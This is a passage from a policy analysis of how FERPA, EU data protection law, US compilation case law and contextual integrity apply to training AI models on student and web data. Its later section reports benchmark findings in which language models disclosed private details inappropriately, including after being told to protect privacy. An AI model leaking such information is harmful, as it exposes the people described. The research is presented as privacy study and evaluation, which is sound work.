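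Even when FERPA applies to a vendor, the Department enforces it mainly against schools. *The case for making edtech companies liable under FERPA* (2025), a Tech Policy Press article, argues that Congress should make vendors directly responsible for their own compliance. Cole describes a House bill, the Parental Rights Relief Act, that would allow private lawsuits over FERPA violations and let courts award attorney's fees. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

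A right to sue might not help a student whose record was only used for training. Federal courts require a concrete injury, and Cole lists the forced disclosure of private information among the harms that courts have traditionally recognized. A student could cite that harm if a model revealed their grade, but would have more difficulty showing an injury if the model trained on the grade and never repeated it.

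### Education Department guidance on AI

The U.S. Department of Education has encouraged schools to use AI without explaining how FERPA applies to training, including whether a vendor could train a model on a pupil's essays. In July 2025, it sent grantees a letter on spending federal money on AI, with principles for responsible use. The law firm F3 Law summarized the letter as allowing existing grants to support AI projects that comply with the applicable laws and regulations, which include FERPA.

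*Strengthening Federal Requirements for AI-Related Student Data Privacy and Governance* (Langevine, 2026), a January policy memo, asked the Department to issue binding guidance and attach conditions to funding. The proposal would have required institutions to limit the use of student data for AI to core educational functions. In April, the Department instead made AI in education a priority for its discretionary grants.

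More than 300 parties commented on that priority. According to the U.S. Department of Education's *Final Priority and Definitions* (2026), several asked that vendors disclose how they collect, protect and destroy student data and whether they use it to train models. Others wanted schools to get parental consent before using AI tools, and some cited FERPA. The Department replied that safety and communication about technology are best decided at "the state and local level" and declined to set federal requirements. It added that it was committed to upholding existing privacy law.

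In late August 2026, the Department released two more documents, its annual letter on student privacy and guidance on classroom technology. The Bruman Group's *The Federal Update* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, reports that the Department used the letter to express concern about disclosures through third-party services and to remind schools that FERPA's redisclosure rules cover information they give to contractors. *USED Releases Guidance on Ed Tech in Schools* (Ellerson Ng, 2026) describes the classroom technology guidance as non-binding. The guidance suggests five questions for schools to ask about a product, covering its purpose, timing, users, duration and evidence of learning, but not what the vendor does with the data.

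Binding rules may come later. Mitropoulos and Richard (2026), in *Higher Ed Rules to Watch*, reported that the Department planned to propose FERPA amendments in September, covering disclosures to vendors, the definition of education records, and enforcement. They warned that such schedules are often aspirational, and no proposal appears to have come out by early December. The Bruman Group expects the definition of education records to broaden, mostly in response to disputes over students' gender identity. That could bring more of the data a vendor holds under FERPA, but it wouldn't affect a newspaper or a forum.

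States and unions have begun to set their own terms. Willis (2026) reported in November, in *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training*, that the state has proposed a student privacy rule that would permit some AI training and would not apply retroactively to existing vendor contracts. Vendors already working in New Mexico's schools could so keep their current terms at least until those contracts end.

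That same month, the American Federation of Teachers and its New York affiliate announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic, which offers a product called Claude for Teachers. Microsoft had signed in September. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may use student and educator information only for authorized educational purposes, and that schools control how long it keeps the data. The terms apply to Anthropic's existing agreements with school districts, so they should protect an essay that a pupil types into the product, but they do not appear to cover a roster that a crawler copied from a university's website.

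## Other tests for combined information

Other approaches to privacy give different answers about a public roster that FERPA leaves developers free to use. European law treats it as personal data, and two US Supreme Court decisions give reasons to protect a collection of facts even when each fact is public. Under contextual integrity, a philosophical theory of privacy, the answer depends on who passes the roster to whom and on what terms.

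### Identifiability in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and it has no directory exception. If Dana rowed for a university in Dublin, the roster would be personal data because it includes Dana's name, even if the rest of it was harmless and it had been published online. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, issued *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) as a consultation draft in July. The draft confirms that the GDPR applies when a company scrapes personal data from public websites to train a model.

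A record without a name is still personal data if someone could identify its subject by "means reasonably likely to be used". The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explains that identifying people means distinguishing them from others in some context, so that someone could treat them differently. For example, a street camera may show several people in black suits and several people walking dogs, but if only one person in a black suit has a dog, the combination identifies that person.

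The Court of Justice of the EU disregards a means of identification if using it is impossible, prohibited by law, or would take disproportionate time, cost and labor. The EDPB interprets these limits narrowly. A company that lacks the skill to re-identify people must still count a method if it could easily hire someone who has that skill. A promise in a contract is not a legal prohibition, and even a legal prohibition may not count if there is evidence that people ignore it. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. A search agent can identify a forum user for a few dollars, which would be hard to call a disproportionate cost.

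The observer in the EDPB's test is very different from the "reasonable person in the school community" described in paragraph (f) of FERPA's definition. The EDPB lists friends, neighbors, investigative journalists, intelligence agencies, unethical companies and cybercriminals as observers who may matter, depending on who could receive the data. In *OC v Commission*, which the EDPB cites, the Court of Justice judged a press release from the viewpoint of investigative journalists because the release was meant for them and their research skills exceed the average person's.

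FERPA disregards what a friend knows about a student's diagnosis, but in Europe that knowledge could make a record personal data. European law also considers available technology, which settles a point about attackers' skill that the Department left open. FERPA protects a record if it identifies a student "with reasonable certainty", whereas European law treats data as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant. A row that fits only Dana and one other student might therefore pass under FERPA but not in Europe, although neither law sets a numerical threshold.

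### Data that is personal for one holder and not another

In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice had to decide whether the same data can be personal for one organization and anonymous for another. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte in pseudonymized form, with codes in place of identities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told the commenters that Deloitte would receive their data.

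According to the press release for the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), a personal opinion relates to the person who holds it, so no further analysis of its content or effects is needed. The court also found that pseudonymized data is not necessarily personal data for everyone, because the codes may prevent an outsider from identifying anyone. But the SRB's duty to inform people depended on what the SRB knew when it collected the comments, so it had to tell them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as confirming that whether data is personal depends on who holds it.

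If the American study of student voting had taken place in Europe, its file could have been personal data for the colleges but anonymous for the researchers at Tufts. The National Student Clearinghouse processes records on the colleges' behalf, so by the EDPB's reasoning it would have to treat the file the same way the colleges would. Tufts decides independently how to use the file, so regulators would consider whether Tufts could identify students, including by using public rosters. Even if the file were anonymous for Tufts, the colleges would still have had to tell students where their data was going. Under FERPA, by contrast, whether the file identifies students mostly doesn't depend on who receives it.

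This relative approach matters less for data that many people will see. According to the EDPB, if an organization is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data is personal for that transfer and indirectly for the organization making it. A company that bought pseudonymized student essays and kept them on its own servers might be able to treat them as anonymous. If it published them as a training dataset, anyone in a student's home town could read them, and the company's claim that they were anonymous would be much weaker.

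### When a model counts as anonymous

Regulators have applied the same idea to models. Ireland's regulator asked the Board in 2024 whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the Board answered that such a model may or may not be anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. Two things must both be insignificantly likely, for every person in the training data:

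- that someone could extract that person's data from the model directly, for example by analyzing its weights;
- that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, even by accident.

The Board concluded that a model's weights can be personal data even if they contain no readable records, because information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters and still be recoverable. Some models automatically fail the test for anonymity, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

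Regulators can expect more testing of a model that anyone can use than of one available only to a company's employees. The EDPB lists several attacks to test for, including membership inference and the reproduction of training text, and notes that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it covers. It also suggests using differential privacy during training to reduce the risk. If a company's documents don't show that its measures worked, a regulator can find that the company has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

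The conditions cover all personal data, not just sensitive data, so a model that reliably recited Dana's home town from the roster would fail them. In experiments, models have recited so much of their training text that few general-purpose models trained on the web seem likely to qualify as anonymous. If a developer trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation, as long as that operation involves no personal data.

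The Board's newer draft on anonymization also separates what a dataset reveals about a person from what anyone could infer from general patterns. In one example, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, and concludes that a new applicant with those attributes is a bad risk. This doesn't make the old records personal data about the applicant, who was never in them. In doubtful cases, the Board suggests repeating the inference without the person's records. If the inference works only when they are included, it depends on that person's data. An auditor applying the four FERPA-based questions would make the same comparison using two models, one trained with the person's records and one without.

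### What the personal data label requires

If the roster is personal data, a developer can still use it with a legal basis. Private companies that scrape the web often rely on "legitimate interest". They must have a lawful and specific interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh it. When weighing these interests, the EDPB tells regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect. Relevant facts include where the data came from, what privacy settings the site offered, and whether the people knew their data was online.

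The risk of combining harmless pages would matter in this balancing, since the identifiability test covers all the named pages regardless of risk. The legal test gives a developer little help in choosing between pages. A race result and a page giving Dana's photograph, dormitory and practice times are equally personal data, and no formula measures how much worse the second is. The EDPB's scraping draft is more practical, suggesting that developers define precise criteria for collection, exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, avoid sites that by their structure contain certain kinds of data, and anonymize or pseudonymize what they keep where feasible.

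Sensitive facts have a much wider effect. The GDPR generally prohibits using health data and a few other special categories of data unless an exception applies. The EDPB cites a Court of Justice ruling against Meta, under which this prohibition covers an entire dataset if someone collects sensitive and ordinary items together, cannot separate them at the time, and has no exception for the sensitive ones. The forum post about treatment for depression could therefore affect the legality of collecting the pages around it. In its scraping draft, the EDPB accepts that an earlier ruling on search engines may help developers who collect such data only incidentally and take measures to avoid collecting or spreading it.

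### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the proposal, data would not necessarily be personal for one organization just because someone else could identify the people it describes. Regulators objected in a joint opinion in February 2026. The IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* quotes their recommendation that the definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not".

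The member states sided with the regulators. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Council of the EU, which represents them, agreed in October 2026 to keep the current definition. But part of the Commission's idea reappears elsewhere in the Council's text. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German article on the agreement, a new Article 25a would treat pseudonymized data as not personal for a third party who can't identify the people in it. The data would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who could. A company processing data on another's behalf would always be subject to the GDPR.

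The Council's text would also state that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train AI, while keeping people's right to object. A training set could contain health data and other special categories of data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position and that the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, with negotiations possible only after that. The change would probably matter more to companies that buy pseudonymized records than to those that scrape pages that name people, because a roster with names is personal data under every version.

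### Compilations in US law

The Supreme Court has twice explained why a collection of facts can be more private than the individual facts, though the United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), a journalist and a press group asked the FBI for a man's rap sheet, a summary of his arrests, charges and convictions. Much of that information is already in public records, and the press group argued that the man could have little privacy interest in facts that had once been public.

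The Court disagreed and let the FBI withhold the file under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act. Justice Stevens wrote that there is a "vast difference" between records scattered across courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". The scattered records had a "practical obscurity" because finding them took a diligent search in many places. The summary removed that protection, even though a determined searcher could have found everything in it.

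*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) extended similar reasoning to police searches. Investigators had obtained 12,898 location points, covering 127 days, from a robbery suspect's phone carrier without a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for a five-justice majority, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their physical movements, even though anyone on the street could have seen the suspect at most of the recorded places. A record of those movements can reveal a person's family, political, religious and sexual associations, and phones create it automatically.

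The reasoning in these cases applies to combinations of public facts that FERPA's directory rules do not expressly cover, such as Dana's photograph, dormitory and practice times. Under *Reporters Committee*, the question would be whether one profile with all three exposes Dana more than separate pages do, and it clearly does. In *Carpenter*, the Court reasoned that a pattern of movements can be private even if each movement is visible, and a timetable of when Dana walks to the boathouse is such a pattern.

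Neither decision binds a private developer, however. *Reporters Committee* interprets a statute on the release of federal records, and *Carpenter* limits government searches. Their reasoning is also hard to apply to a training corpus, where Dana's pages are scattered among trillions of words, more like the old courthouse files than a rap sheet. The summary appears only when a user asks a model for everything it can find on Dana, so by this reasoning the system that answers would deserve more scrutiny than the corpus.

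The most common criticism is that nobody can tell when a set of facts becomes a compilation. In *Carpenter*, the majority held that access to seven days of location records was a search and declined to decide about shorter periods. Justice Gorsuch asked in dissent why the line should be seven days rather than ten, three or one, and pointed out that the seven-day request had produced only two days of records. The legal scholar Orin Kerr had raised the same problem in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012), arguing that courts would have to decide how long surveillance may last and which kinds of surveillance to add together. A developer would face the same questions about Dana's five pages, and neither case settles whether two of them are too many.

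*Reporters Committee* drew the opposite criticism from Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, who thought the majority's rule was too rigid. The rule categorically barred releasing private citizens' rap sheets to third parties, even though some criminal records are of real public interest. A clear rule is apparently possible for a single type of file, such as a rap sheet, but web pages are too varied for one.

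Practical obscurity is also disappearing, because AI systems can now cheaply profile a named person from scattered records in minutes. A court could conclude that compilations add little harm because anyone can make one, or that people need more protection now that searching is no longer slow and expensive enough to protect them. The 1989 opinion supports the second conclusion better, since the Court was reacting to computers' ability to keep and combine information that people would once have forgotten.

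### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, developed the theory of contextual integrity in the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and later in a book. She defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information, not as secrecy. She describes a flow by five features: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). If a doctor tells a patient's employer about an illness that the patient disclosed in confidence, the subject and the information stay the same, but the recipient and the terms change, and the flow breaks the norms of medicine.

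Under this theory, a new practice that departs from established norms is a warning sign but isn't automatically wrong. Whether it is acceptable depends on whom it harms or benefits, and on whether it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. For example, a university publishes a roster so that supporters can follow the team. A model that tells a spectator which seat Dana rows in continues that flow of information. If the model instead combines the roster with the campus directory to tell a stranger when Dana will be alone, the recipient and the terms of sharing are different, and the disclosure isn't justified just because each fact was already public.

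Asking who receives a fact, and for what purpose, can show why it is harmless in one setting and risky in another. Mireshghallah and Li describe how ChatGPT's research tool found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a web page's code. Most people would happily tell a friend their cat's name, but a thief could use it to answer a security question and reset a password. FERPA has no category for a fact like this, and the GDPR would treat it as personal data without showing why it was risky.

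Researchers have used the theory to test whether language models withhold private information when they should. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave models scenarios that varied the information, recipient and purpose. GPT-4 revealed private information in 39 percent of the cases where people would not have, and ChatGPT in 57 percent. In *PrivacyLens*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models as assistants with access to tools and private messages. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26 percent of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39 percent. Models were often better at answering questions about privacy norms than at following them.

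A later benchmark, *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing how disclosures accumulate. It gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 details each, any of which might be necessary for one task and inappropriate for another. GPT-5 wrongly revealed 0.1 percent of the details after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. Running the same prompts five times raised the figure to 25.1 percent because the model revealed different details each time, so an audit of single answers would have missed most of these disclosures.

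Training can improve this behavior. Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded models for completing tasks without inappropriate disclosures. About 700 artificial examples were enough to reduce leaks substantially, and the improvement carried over to PrivacyLens. All these results come from models that newer ones have replaced, so the rates are weak evidence about current products.

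A more basic difficulty in applying the results to a corpus is that the benchmarks test what a model does with information in its prompt or memory, not whether a developer should have trained on that information. In *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models* (2025), Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that much of this research borrows the theory's name without following its main principles. For example, asking people how sensitive a fact seems is not the same as finding out the norms of a hospital or a rowing team.

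There may be no settled norms for training. The recipient of Dana's roster could be the developer, the model or everyone who later uses the model, and the university attached no terms to the public page. Companies' own rules keep changing, so if their current practice defined the norm, a single policy update could reverse it. Mireshghallah and Li report that Anthropic used to train on users' conversations only if users had deliberately submitted them, but in September 2025 it began training on consumer conversations unless users opted out. It also extended storage from 30 days to five years for users who didn't opt out.

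*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown et al., 2022) proposes training only on text that people explicitly wrote for public use. This would exclude many private messages but allow a roster, which is clearly meant for the public. The proposal addresses who may read the text but not what a model may combine it with. A developer using contextual integrity would probably get clearer answers by judging the model's responses, since each response at least has a known question and a person asking it.

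### The tests side by side

The table compares these tests with paragraph (f) of FERPA's definition.

| Test | What it turns on | Whose knowledge matters | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERPA, paragraph (f) | Whether facts identify a student with reasonable certainty | An average person at the school, without personal knowledge of the circumstances | Bundles of named directory facts |
| GDPR identifiability | Whether someone could distinguish a person from others | Anyone who has or may receive the data, with the help they could reasonably get | Doesn't separate harmless pages from dangerous ones |
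| Opinion 28/2024 | Whether someone could obtain a person's training data from the model | Anyone likely to gain access to the model, including unintended users | Facts the model finds by searching the web |
| *Reporters Committee* and *Carpenter* | How much more a collection reveals than its scattered parts | Someone who would otherwise have to search or watch for each fact | No clear threshold, and no force against private developers |
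| Contextual integrity | Whether a flow fits the norms of its setting | The actual recipient | Unsettled norms for training |
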